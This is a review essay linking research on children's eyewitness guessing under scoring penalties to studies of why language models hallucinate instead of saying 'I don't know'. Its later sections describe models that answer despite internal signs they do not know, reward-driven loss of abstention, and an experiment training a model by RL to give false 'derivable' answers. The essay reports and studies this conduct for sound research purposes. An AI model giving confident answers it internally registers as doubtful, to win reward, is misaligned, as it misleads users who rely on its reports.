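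The harsher rule led children to skip about 3.4 more questions, of which they would have got about 1.4, or roughly 40%, right. That is a little below the break-even confidence in the first game. Children in the first game would therefore have scored higher by skipping these questions too, but only by about half a point in total, so their decisions were close to the best available to them.

### When one mistake costs everything

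The usual break-even formula doesn't apply to the second game, because the cost of a mistake grows with the number of points at stake. Suppose a child has decided to give n answers, and the chance that all of them are right is Q. If she stops there, she wins nQ points on average. If she adds another answer that has probability p of being right, independently of the others, she wins (n + 1)Qp on average. Adding it pays when this is more than nQ, or

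**p > n / (n + 1).**

A child should risk a second answer only if she is more than 50% sure of it, and a twentieth only if she is more than 95% sure. The children gave 20 answers on average, so even the answer they were least sure of should have been at least 95% likely to be right. But on average only 88% of their answers were right, and the ones they were least sure of must have been right less often.

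Under the rules, a single mistake lost a child all her points, and 60 of the 80 children made at least one. If each answer had an 88% chance of being right, a child would do best to give only 8 answers, which would win her an average of 2.9 points. Giving 20 would win her about 1.6.

The children withheld more answers under the harsher rule, but not nearly enough. A likely reason is that a child can feel sure of each answer without noticing how easily one of twenty could be wrong. Indifference is probably not the reason, since Koriat and colleagues say the children seemed to take the threat of losing everything seriously. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer is easier to follow, because a child can judge each answer separately.

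### Playing again a year later

In the third experiment, 51 of the children who had been allowed to skip questions in the first game answered the same questions a year later, without seeing the slide show again. They first played a game in which they gained one point for each correct answer and lost one for each mistake. Then they had to answer every question, and finally they played a game in which a single mistake lost them all their points. The table compares the results with those from the first two experiments. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows what the score out of 30 would have been if each mistake had lost one point.

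| When and how the children answered | Questions skipped | Quantity | Accuracy | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, had to answer | 0 | 68% | 68% | 11.0 |
| Same day, a mistake cost one point | 6.6 | 63% | 81% | 14.5 |
| Same day, a mistake cost everything | 10.0 | 58% | 88% | 14.8 |
| A year later, had to answer | 0 | 38% | 38% | −7.1 |
| A year later, a mistake cost one point | 12.5 | 28% | 50% | −0.6 |
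| A year later, a mistake cost everything | 21.8 | 17% | 65% | 2.0 |

After a year, children skipped about twice as many questions as before, but only 49.6% of the answers they gave were right. They would have scored slightly higher by skipping every question, for a score of 0. The older children were right 56% of the time and gained points, while the younger ones were right 44% of the time and lost points.

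Skipping questions still helped the children a lot, since answering everything would have lowered their scores by another 6 or 7 points. But they didn't become cautious enough to make up for how much they had forgotten. When one mistake could lose them everything, they skipped another nine questions, and these choices would have earned more points under the milder rule too. On the day of the slide show, the same change had made almost no difference to the score.

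The gain in accuracy is unlikely to come from the children remembering more. The harsher round always came last, after they had been through the questions twice, which could have helped their memory, but they gave fewer right answers in it than in the first round.

Koriat and colleagues were surprised by how inaccurate the children were, because adults' accuracy stays fairly stable over time. They suggest that children's understanding of events changes a lot in a year, and that false memories which fit their new understanding may be especially hard to detect. Long delays don't always have such a large effect. Koriat and colleagues cite a study by Poole and White in which children aged four to eight answered open-ended questions about an event two years earlier, and 20% of what they reported was wrong, compared with 7% for adults. Open-ended questions make it easy to leave out doubtful details,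 whereas the 30 questions about the cat and the picnic asked about them directly.

### Rewards for answering unanswerable questions

Koriat and colleagues asked only about things the children had seen. Claudia Roebers and several co-authors tested younger children, aged six to eight, and later added unanswerable questions. *Efectos de los incentivos en la regulación estratégica de los testimonios infantiles* (Hernández Blasi and Roebers, 2007) reviews these German studies and then reports a replication in Spain.

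In 2001, Roebers, Moga and Schneider showed children a video and questioned them three weeks later, with open questions such as how much money a boy had in his pocket. One group had to answer everything. A second could say "I don't know", and a third had the same option but also won a token for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Accuracy was higher in the second group than in the first, and highest in the third, even among the six-year-olds. The tokens therefore improved accuracy beyond the effect of permission to say "I don't know", a comparison the Israeli experiment did not include.

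Roebers and Fernandez used the same three groups in 2002, but also asked misleading and unanswerable questions. The video showed a mother cat but not how many kittens she had. The interviewer asked some children how many there were, and suggested to others that there were five. Hernández Blasi and Roebers report that children controlled their answers better when they had more incentive to be accurate, including on both forms of unanswerable question. Brubacher and colleagues add that the children who could win rewards said "I don't know" most often.

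Whether these children were penalized for wrong answers matters for explaining the result, but the two accounts differ. Brubacher and colleagues say that both the 2001 and the 2002 experiments had penalties. Hernández Blasi and Roebers say that in 2002 children earned a token for a right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one. The second account is probably more reliable, because Roebers worked on that experiment.

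The Spanish replication suggests how the confusion might have arisen. In that experiment, 30 cardboard coins lay between the child and the interviewer, one for each question. A right answer moved a coin to the child, a wrong answer moved one to the interviewer, and "I don't know" left it in the middle. A wrong answer looked like a loss, but it left the child with as many coins as "I don't know" would have. If the 2002 game worked the same way, readers could reasonably disagree about whether it penalized wrong answers.

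For a child who cares only about her own coins, λ is then 0, and she should always guess. If she also wants to beat the interviewer, a wrong answer puts her one coin further behind, and the game works like the one with a one-point penalty. So if children lost no coins for wrong answers in the 2002 study, the number of coins they could earn cannot explain why rewards made them abstain more. They may have disliked seeing the interviewer win, or taken the game as a sign that accuracy mattered.

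### Is it the reward or the feedback?

The children who won tokens in these experiments also learned straight away whether each answer was right, so their improvement might have come from the feedback rather than the tokens. In 2005, Roebers and Schneider separated the effects of feedback and rewards by dividing six- to eight-year-olds into four groups, all of whom could say "I don't know". The first group received neither feedback nor rewards. The second heard after each answer whether it was right, but won nothing. The third played for rewards that the interviewer counted up at the end, and the fourth received a reward immediately after each right answer.

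The fourth group gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than any other group, on both open and misleading questions. The other three groups didn't differ, so neither reward nor feedback seemed to help on its own. Brubacher and colleagues conclude that young children can monitor their memories effectively but may need both motivation and continuous feedback to do so.

However, the Israeli children skipped more questions when a mistake could make them lose everything, even though they wrote their answers in a booklet and got no feedback during the game. They were slightly older on average, which may be part of the reason. Another part may be that a penalty gives a child an immediate reason to skip, even if she won't learn her score until later. According to Hernández Blasi and Roebers, the 2005 experiment didn't penalize mistakes, so its rewards gave children a reason to answer well but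 no reason to abstain.

The children who got both rewards and feedback also gave more right answers, which skipping questions can't explain. They must have searched their memories harder or become more willing to contradict the interviewer. All the questions in the 2005 experiment were answerable, so it didn't test whether feedback and rewards together teach children to admit ignorance.

### The Spanish replication

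Hernández Blasi and Roebers repeated the experiment with 240 children aged six to eight in Castellón, and put the unanswerable questions back in. The children watched a seven-minute video about six friends who find treasure beneath a ruined castle. Three weeks later, an interviewer asked each child 16 answerable and 8 unanswerable questions, half open and half misleading, along with 6 easy ones to keep the interviewer credible.

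The table shows how the children answered the 16 answerable questions. The figures for open questions are averages of the three age groups' results.

| What the children received | Misleading: right | Misleading: wrong | Open: accuracy | Open: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 17% | 79% | 42% | 38% |
| Permission and coins at the end | 28% | 68% | 41% | 33% |
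| Permission and feedback | 35% | 62% | 44% | 39% |
| Permission, coins and feedback | 41% | 57% | 44% | 34% |

On misleading questions, all three other groups did better than the children who had only permission. Coins with feedback worked better than coins at the end, but not reliably better than feedback alone. This fits poorly with the German finding that children need both. Among the eight-year-olds, though, only the combination reduced wrong answers.

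Children rarely said "I don't know" to a misleading question, so nearly all of the improvement came from children correcting the interviewer. The eight-year-olds said "I don't know" to 8.4% of these questions when they only had permission to do so, but to less than 1% when they also received feedback, with or without coins.

Incentives had no reliable effect on answers to the open questions. Accuracy was so similar in the four groups that a larger experiment would probably not have found much either. Four German experiments had found that incentives improved accuracy on such questions, which counts against one explanation Hernández Blasi and Roebers consider, that open questions are simply harder. They also doubt that translation errors explain the result, because they asked about each detail in both an open and a misleading form. They suggest that German and Spanish children might differ,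 which only further experiments could show.

Feedback could have helped children with misleading questions by teaching them that the interviewer's suggestions are unreliable. After agreeing with the interviewer a few times and learning that her answers were wrong, a child could do better by disagreeing, even if she remembered no more of the video. This wouldn't work for open questions, which don't suggest an answer.

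The results for unanswerable questions are less encouraging. Children said "I don't know" to 50.3% of the open ones, and neither coins nor feedback changed this. They said it to only 7.2% of the misleading ones. The only reliable difference on the misleading questions was between children who received feedback alone, who abstained on 10.8%, and children who also won coins, who abstained on 2.9%, the lowest rate of any group. Hernández Blasi and Roebers count this as a limited positive effect, but no group did reliably better than the children who were only given permission to say "I don't know."

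The coins may have caused this, because "I don't know" never earned one, even though it was the only reply the researchers counted as correct for an unanswerable question. A child who wanted coins had nothing to gain by admitting ignorance, and she couldn't tell in advance which questions had no answer. The same incentive could explain why both groups with coins said "I don't know" slightly less often to answerable open questions, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

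### A penalty of three points

A larger penalty should make guessing at unanswerable questions less attractive. *The impact of retrieval processes, age, general achievement level, and test scoring* (Krebs and Roebers, 2011) tested Swiss schoolchildren aged nine to twelve on a film about how factories make sugar. The children saw the film twice, a week apart, and then filled in 24 blanks in sentences about it. Seven were unanswerable, including one for the number of pieces of sugar beet cut per hour.

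The children first had to fill in every blank and rate their confidence in each answer. They could then cross out any answers they thought were wrong. For 73 of the 150 children, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and a crossed-out answer scored zero, so keeping an answer raised the expected score only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. The other 77 children had no scoring rule.

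Crossing out answers raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points across both groups. Krebs and Roebers don't compare how well the two groups chose which answers to cross out, so this improvement isn't evidence that the penalty helped.

Children who faced the penalty crossed out wrong answers more reliably when the film had contained the right answer than when the question was unanswerable and they had invented one. (One remark in the paper's discussion gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.) Older children and those whom teachers rated as high achievers were better at crossing out wrong answers in general, and their advantage was greater when the question had an answer.

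The confidence ratings may explain why the penalty didn't remove more of the invented answers. On answerable questions, children whose ratings better separated their right answers from their wrong ones also made better decisions about what to cross out (the correlation was 0.79 at ages nine to ten and 0.70 at eleven to twelve). For unanswerable questions, Krebs and Roebers measured how much less confident each child was than on answerable ones. This difference was only weakly correlated with how many invented answers the child crossed out (0.28 and 0.25). Even children who felt less sure of their inventions often left them in. The children first had to write something in every blank, which may have made this worse because each invention was already on the page as an answer by the time they could abstain.

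## Why do language models guess?

The Swiss children knew that each wrong answer would lose them three points. Most tests of language models don't deduct points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep guessing. They trace the origin of the guessing to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text.

### Invented facts from true text

Even a language model trained only on true statements would produce some false ones. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with judging whether they are true. They use a quiz in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, and we can use these probabilities to answer the quiz. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the answer is "true" when a statement's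 probability is above 1/E and "false" otherwise.

Let q be the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong. When it makes statements of its own, the share of false ones obeys

**error rate ≥ 2q − V/E − δ.**

Here V is the number of plausible true statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model makes statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the text.

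The model can make two kinds of mistake on the quiz. It may give some falsehoods a probability above 1/E. If these are a tenth of all falsehoods, their probabilities add up to more than a tenth, so they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. It may also give some true statements a probability below that cutoff. If these make up a tenth of the training text, about a tenth of a calibrated model's output will be statements below the cutoff. True statements below the cutoff can make up at most V/E of the whole output, so falsehoods make up the rest of that tenth. The error rate is therefore roughly the sum of the two tenths, while q is their average, which explains the factor of 2.

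If a person's birthday never appeared in the text, no pattern separates the right date from the other 364. The model can then do no better than chance on the quiz, so q is 1/2 and the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364 − δ. If δ is small, nearly every birthday the model states for such people will be wrong.

Pretraining keeps δ, the measure of miscalibration, small because a miscalibrated model could fit the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model could avoid all errors by saying "I don't know" to everything, or by answering only from a fixed list of facts and declining the rest, but it would imitate the text poorly, because people who mention a birthday usually give the date.

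Such gaps matter more often when more facts are rare. Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of them belong to people whose birthday it gives only once. We can estimate, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, that about 200 of the next 1,000 birthdays from the same sources would belong to people the model has never read about. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a newly pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

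Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. Its successor R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like V3's to a poor model of the task, which a better model can fix.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, counted a statement as a fact only if it belonged to the kind of documents the model was trained on. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" whenever it said something true that Wikipedia left out. The 2025 proof instead sorts statements into true and false. It still assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, but the mistakes in real text should only add to the model's errors.

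### How a guesser wins

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of making these guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten popular benchmarks would reward abstaining. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that includes invented information.

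Three hypothetical models with the same knowledge take a multiple-choice test with 100 questions and four options each. They are sure of 60 answers, can narrow another 20 down to two options, and have no idea about the last 20. They differ only in when they abstain, and the table shows how each would score on average.

| What the model answers | Right | Wrong | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1/2 | Score, λ = 3 |
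|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 60 it is sure of | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Those and the 20 it has narrowed down | 70 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 40 |
| Everything | 75 | 25 | 75 | 62.5 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that answers everything scores 15 points higher than the one that never gets anything wrong. A developer choosing among the three models by benchmark score would pick the one that guesses. People face the same incentive in school exams, but Kalai and colleagues note that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside exams, while models are always in "test-taking" mode.

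### Stating the penalty in the question

Each of the three models in the table scores highest under one of the penalties. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model has no basis for choosing among these policies, and developers will disagree about which is right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state how confident the model should be before answering and the penalty for a mistake. Some exams for people already work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and the American SAT once did.

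They also want these instructions in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. Researchers have built many separate tests of hallucination, but a model that does well on those by abstaining will still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

The remedy may not help ordinary users, who don't state a penalty for wrong answers. A model might learn to be careful when a question states a threshold and keep guessing otherwise, which would improve its test scores without helping the person who asks for a birthday. Developers would still have to choose a threshold for questions that come without one. The remedy also works only if a model can tell how likely it is to be right.

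Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, but they say three categories are better than two. A date that is off by a day counts as wrong, just like one that is off by a century, and no category fits a hedge such as "sometime in autumn" or a biography with one false sentence among fifty true ones. Web search may reduce a model's need to guess, but right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing.

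All this shows that guessing earns more reward than abstaining, but not that this has changed how models behave. To show that, we need to compare models before and after training with such a reward.

### What ordinary RL does to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song made this comparison with four small open models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They trained the models by RL on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0.

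Before and after training, they gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems, 246 competition problems they had made unsolvable, and 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. They added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

In one of the competition problems, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers start with 1. Without that detail, nobody can work out which number was erased, but a model trained by ordinary RL assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37. Some of the Spanish pupils similarly made up the missing number in a word problem.

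All four models abstained less after training, on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from abstaining on 30% of the word problems to 8%. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the trained model abstained on 2% of the questions or fewer. The tendency to abstain was fairly weak to begin with, and RL removed most of it. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the final answer, so they may have missed some other ways of declining.

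The reward is one explanation for the drop, since a guess might earn a point and abstaining never could. But the training problems were also all solvable, so the models may have learned that every maths problem has an answer, as schoolchildren seem to learn from their textbooks. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but training on the same problems with a penalty for wrong answers would help, because it would change only the reward.

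### Reasoning models and missing information

A larger set of tests, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. The researchers compiled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tried them on 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers also made unsolvable versions of well-known maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

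They measured how often a model abstained when it should have. They defined abstention broadly, counting caveats and requests for more detail as well as "I don't know". Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample.

How often models abstained varied between datasets, from almost every time on one set of questions that nobody can answer to almost never on a set of medical questions with details missing. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. In general, models rarely abstained on answerable questions.

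Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering, with the models they were built from. They found that reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average, although it made answers to solvable problems more accurate.

This figure is not direct evidence about RL, because the developers of both reasoning models had fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models. Tülu 3 provides better evidence, since its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on people's preferences mostly improved abstention. The last stage, RL with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced it. The exception was questions with missing details, where abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

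The researchers cut off the reasoning after a set length and made the model give a final answer, but this didn't force it to guess, because it could still abstain in that answer. Allowing more reasoning didn't increase abstention. In one of the reasoning models, it left abstention unchanged on one set of maths problems and lowered it on another.

The reasoning often expressed doubt, but a definite answer still followed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect that a problem is unsolvable but still don't abstain. Similarly, some of the Grenoble pupils expressed doubt but still gave the captain's age.

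Instructions helped somewhat. When Kirichenko and colleagues described the kinds of question that models shouldn't answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, without much over-abstention. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, RL reduced abstention even with a one-line instruction permitting "I don't know". The two experiments used different models, but children also did better when given an example of a question that the story didn't answer than when only told they could say "I don't know".

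### Closed and open questions

Children guess far more at yes/no questions than at wh- questions, and models trained with right-or-wrong grading may do the same. A blind guess is right far more often on a yes/no question, so reinforcement learning is likely to encourage guessing much more strongly on those questions.

A good test would ask a model about the same missing fact in both forms. Kirichenko and colleagues group the questions in AbstentionBench by what makes them unanswerable, not by form, so their results don't settle the matter. They mention a 2025 study by Madhusudhan and colleagues that used multiple-choice questions with the correct option missing, but a study of one form can't show a difference between forms.

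But models also guess at open questions. DeepSeek-V3 made up three birthdays in reply to one, and most of the competition problems that Shi and colleagues' models failed to decline were open too. Children seem to guess at wh- questions mainly when an answer comes easily to mind, as a colour does. A language model can produce a plausible continuation of almost any question, so most questions may be as easy for a model to guess at as the colour of the car is for a child.

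### How often current models guess

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm that asks factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. The firm takes all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and works out what share of them it answered wrongly:

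**hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).**

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%.

At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The published scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, since replaced by a newer version, imply a rate of about 69%.

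A model can have a high rate even if most of its answers are right. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as in the prize game with a one-point penalty. We can use this score and the other published figures to work out roughly what two of the models did.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
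|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

Claude answered more of the questions correctly, so it would score higher under right-or-wrong grading. Gemini would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about half a point. These figures don't show how many of the skipped questions Gemini could have answered.

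Developers can reduce guessing quickly. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had brought the rate down from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing correct answers. (The firm dropped the easiest questions in October, so the 51% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% aren't comparable.)

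Kalai and colleagues doubted that adding tests of hallucination would change much while the main benchmarks kept rewarding guesses. But one such test now counts towards a main ranking, as one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A model can therefore climb the ranking by guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. This fits the argument that scoring shapes behaviour, though nobody outside Google knows whether the ranking prompted the change.

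The firm describes its rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. But the rate counts wrong answers, and some of these may be falsehoods that the model learned from its training text as firmly as any fact. A penalty would do little to reduce those errors unless the model could also detect that the answers were doubtful.

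## Do language models know when they do not know?

Psychologists asked whether children who guess don't realize that they don't know the answer, or realize it but don't say so. Researchers can study this more directly in a language model, because they can ask it the same question repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts, and can record its internal activity as it answers.

Researchers measure a model's uncertainty in three main ways. They ask it how confident it is, check whether it gives the same answer on repeated attempts, or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

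Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave an optimistic early answer in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers they rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. They could also judge whether their own answers were correct, and did so better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer did so well, but their predictions became poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

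### Asking for a number

Later models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, which were 88% confident on average but right only 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones.

In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to be close. When "close" meant within a year, they were 34% confident on average, but the true chance was about 10%. People are also overconfident on hard questions, and Michael and colleagues note that this can happen whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely. A model that is overconfident on hard questions may therefore still have a real but noisy sense of its uncertainty.

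Reasoning models did much better on this test. Across all its versions, they were 53.5% confident and had a 54.2% chance of being right, while the other models were 66.5% confident and had a 52.8% chance. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results. The four reasoning models it tested often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. They were also typically overconfident across all their answers, which is better evidence of overconfidence, since even a perfectly calibrated model gets a tenth of the answers it is 90% confident in wrong.

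Longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 was better calibrated at standard or high reasoning effort than at low effort.

Their test also included 50 questions whose answers a model could not know, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The models had to choose one of four options and give the probability that their choice was right. They generally gave a probability of 25%, the chance of a blind guess, although the better models were right considerably more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by far the worst calibrated of the 15 models, was slightly underconfident on these questions, though it was severely overconfident about the exact wording of well-known books.

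Models can recognise a question as unanswerable when asked for a probability. They have more trouble with facts they might have learned. Asking for a number may also affect their answers because, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution, stated confidence can partly reflect the wording of the instructions.

### Repeating the question

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, at least two of which had to be wrong. If a model has learned nothing about a birthday, it assigns many dates about the same probability, so its answers will vary between attempts. Checking whether the answers agree doesn't rely on the model to describe its own uncertainty, but it requires several attempts at each question and misses mistakes the model makes consistently.

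Consistent mistakes often concern well-known people. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model stating that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. His name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, and the same association helps the model say correctly that he studied there.

To separate such errors from plain guesses, they asked two small open models to complete 12,293 factual statements, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to see how much each answer depended on it. Llama-3-8B got 3,506 right. Another 1,406 answers were wrong but depended strongly on the name, like the one about Obama, and 7,381 were wrong and depended on it only weakly. For the weakly dependent errors, the model spread its probability over many possible answers. For the strongly dependent ones, it concentrated its probability on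 a few, as it did when it was right, and methods based on agreement did poorly at telling these errors from correct answers.

### Reading internal activity

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. To build a probe, researchers record these numbers for answers they have already marked as right or wrong, then find a weighted sum that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They test the probe on answers they didn't use to build it. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

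Cheang and colleagues tested several probes on Llama-3-8B. The best scored 0.93 at separating right answers from errors that depended weakly on the name in the question, but only 0.69 for errors that depended on it strongly. The probability the model gave its answer scored 0.86 and 0.49 on the same two comparisons. The researchers conclude that a model's internal activity mainly shows whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They defined the two groups of errors by how the model processed the name, which explains some of the difference in scores. Even so, these methods would often miss errors that depend strongly on the name, such as a wrong answer about Obama's birthplace.

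A probe trained on one subject may also fail on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes transferred between two sets of maths problems but not reliably from logic to maths.

Other results are more favourable. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe that allows for a third possibility besides true and false and worked across city locations, medical uses of drugs and definitions of words. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well among five types of true and false statement. A probe trained on one type of lying usually ranked those statements backwards (AUROC 0.28), but a probe trained on all the types together did well on every one.

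A probe's failure on a new subject suggests that a model trained to abstain on one subject may not abstain appropriately on others. The model may still have a signal on the new subject, but in a different form.

### The familiar-name circuit

Probes show that a model contains information, but not that it uses that information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answers a question about a person or declines. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and tested them by strengthening or weakening each one.

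The researchers gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the usual chat format, and it continued with "pickleball". When they asked in the chat format what sport Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

In a chat, the model's "can't answer" features are active by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress them. Michael Jordan's name activates the familiar-name features, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport he plays. Batkin's name does not activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

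The circuit fails when the model has learned a name but not the fact it is asked for. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a plausible answer, a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, which helped to suppress the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Rohwer and colleagues similarly suggest that young children guess because they mistake familiarity for knowledge.

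This is only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In other models, the signal may not lead to a refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a pattern of activity that perfectly separated invented places, such as "Norlandia", from real ones. But this pattern made refusal less likely when somebody asked for Norlandia's capital. A much larger part of the model's activity, which mostly copied the place's name into the answer, outweighed it.

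### When a model answers anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, probes on reasoning models usually distinguished solvable from unsolvable maths problems with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning, but the models often answered the unsolvable ones anyway. Some models repeated themselves until they reached their output limit. When the researchers interrupted them and demanded an answer, they said "I don't know" at least once in more than half of these cases.

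The probes may partly have detected obvious defects in the text, since some of the problems were missing their question. But the researchers also monitored the probes' signal while the models reasoned, and encouraged a model to abstain when the signal suggested that the problem was unsolvable. One small model then abstained on 61% of unsolvable problems, up from 17%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only one percentage point. This is good evidence that the model had been failing to act on information it already had.

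Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether such information survives RL that rewards false answers. They gave a small open model facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Before RL, they fitted a probe that could tell whether the conclusion followed with 99% accuracy. They then trained the model with RL that rewarded it for saying "derivable" (that the conclusion follows) even without a valid proof.

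In ten runs, the model ended up labeling at least 99% of the underivable conclusions derivable. Yet the original probe, without being refitted, still usually scored derivable conclusions higher than underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

However, RL had shifted the probe's scores. Before RL, a score above 0 meant that the conclusion was derivable. After RL, even underivable conclusions averaged between 2 and 13, while derivable ones averaged between 22 and 27. With the original cutoff of 0, the probe's result would have matched the model's false answer on 55–98% of the underivable conclusions. A higher cutoff would have separated most of them from the derivable ones, so RL had changed the model's answers without erasing the distinction between true and false ones.

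The result may not extend to missing knowledge. Each puzzle contained everything needed to solve it, so the probe detected the solution to a problem rather than a sense of ignorance. On harder puzzles, the probe was only 90% accurate before RL, though it still scored about 0.90 to 0.95 after the model's honesty collapsed. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that the models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* could recognise unsolvable problems even after RL had nearly stopped them from abstaining.

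### Does confidence control abstention?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's responses when it had to choose an answer (forced report) with its responses when it could abstain (free report). They first asked it 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it gave its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

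GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its original confidence was low, and this confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question did. But it was poor at choosing which questions to skip. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. Assuming its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right.

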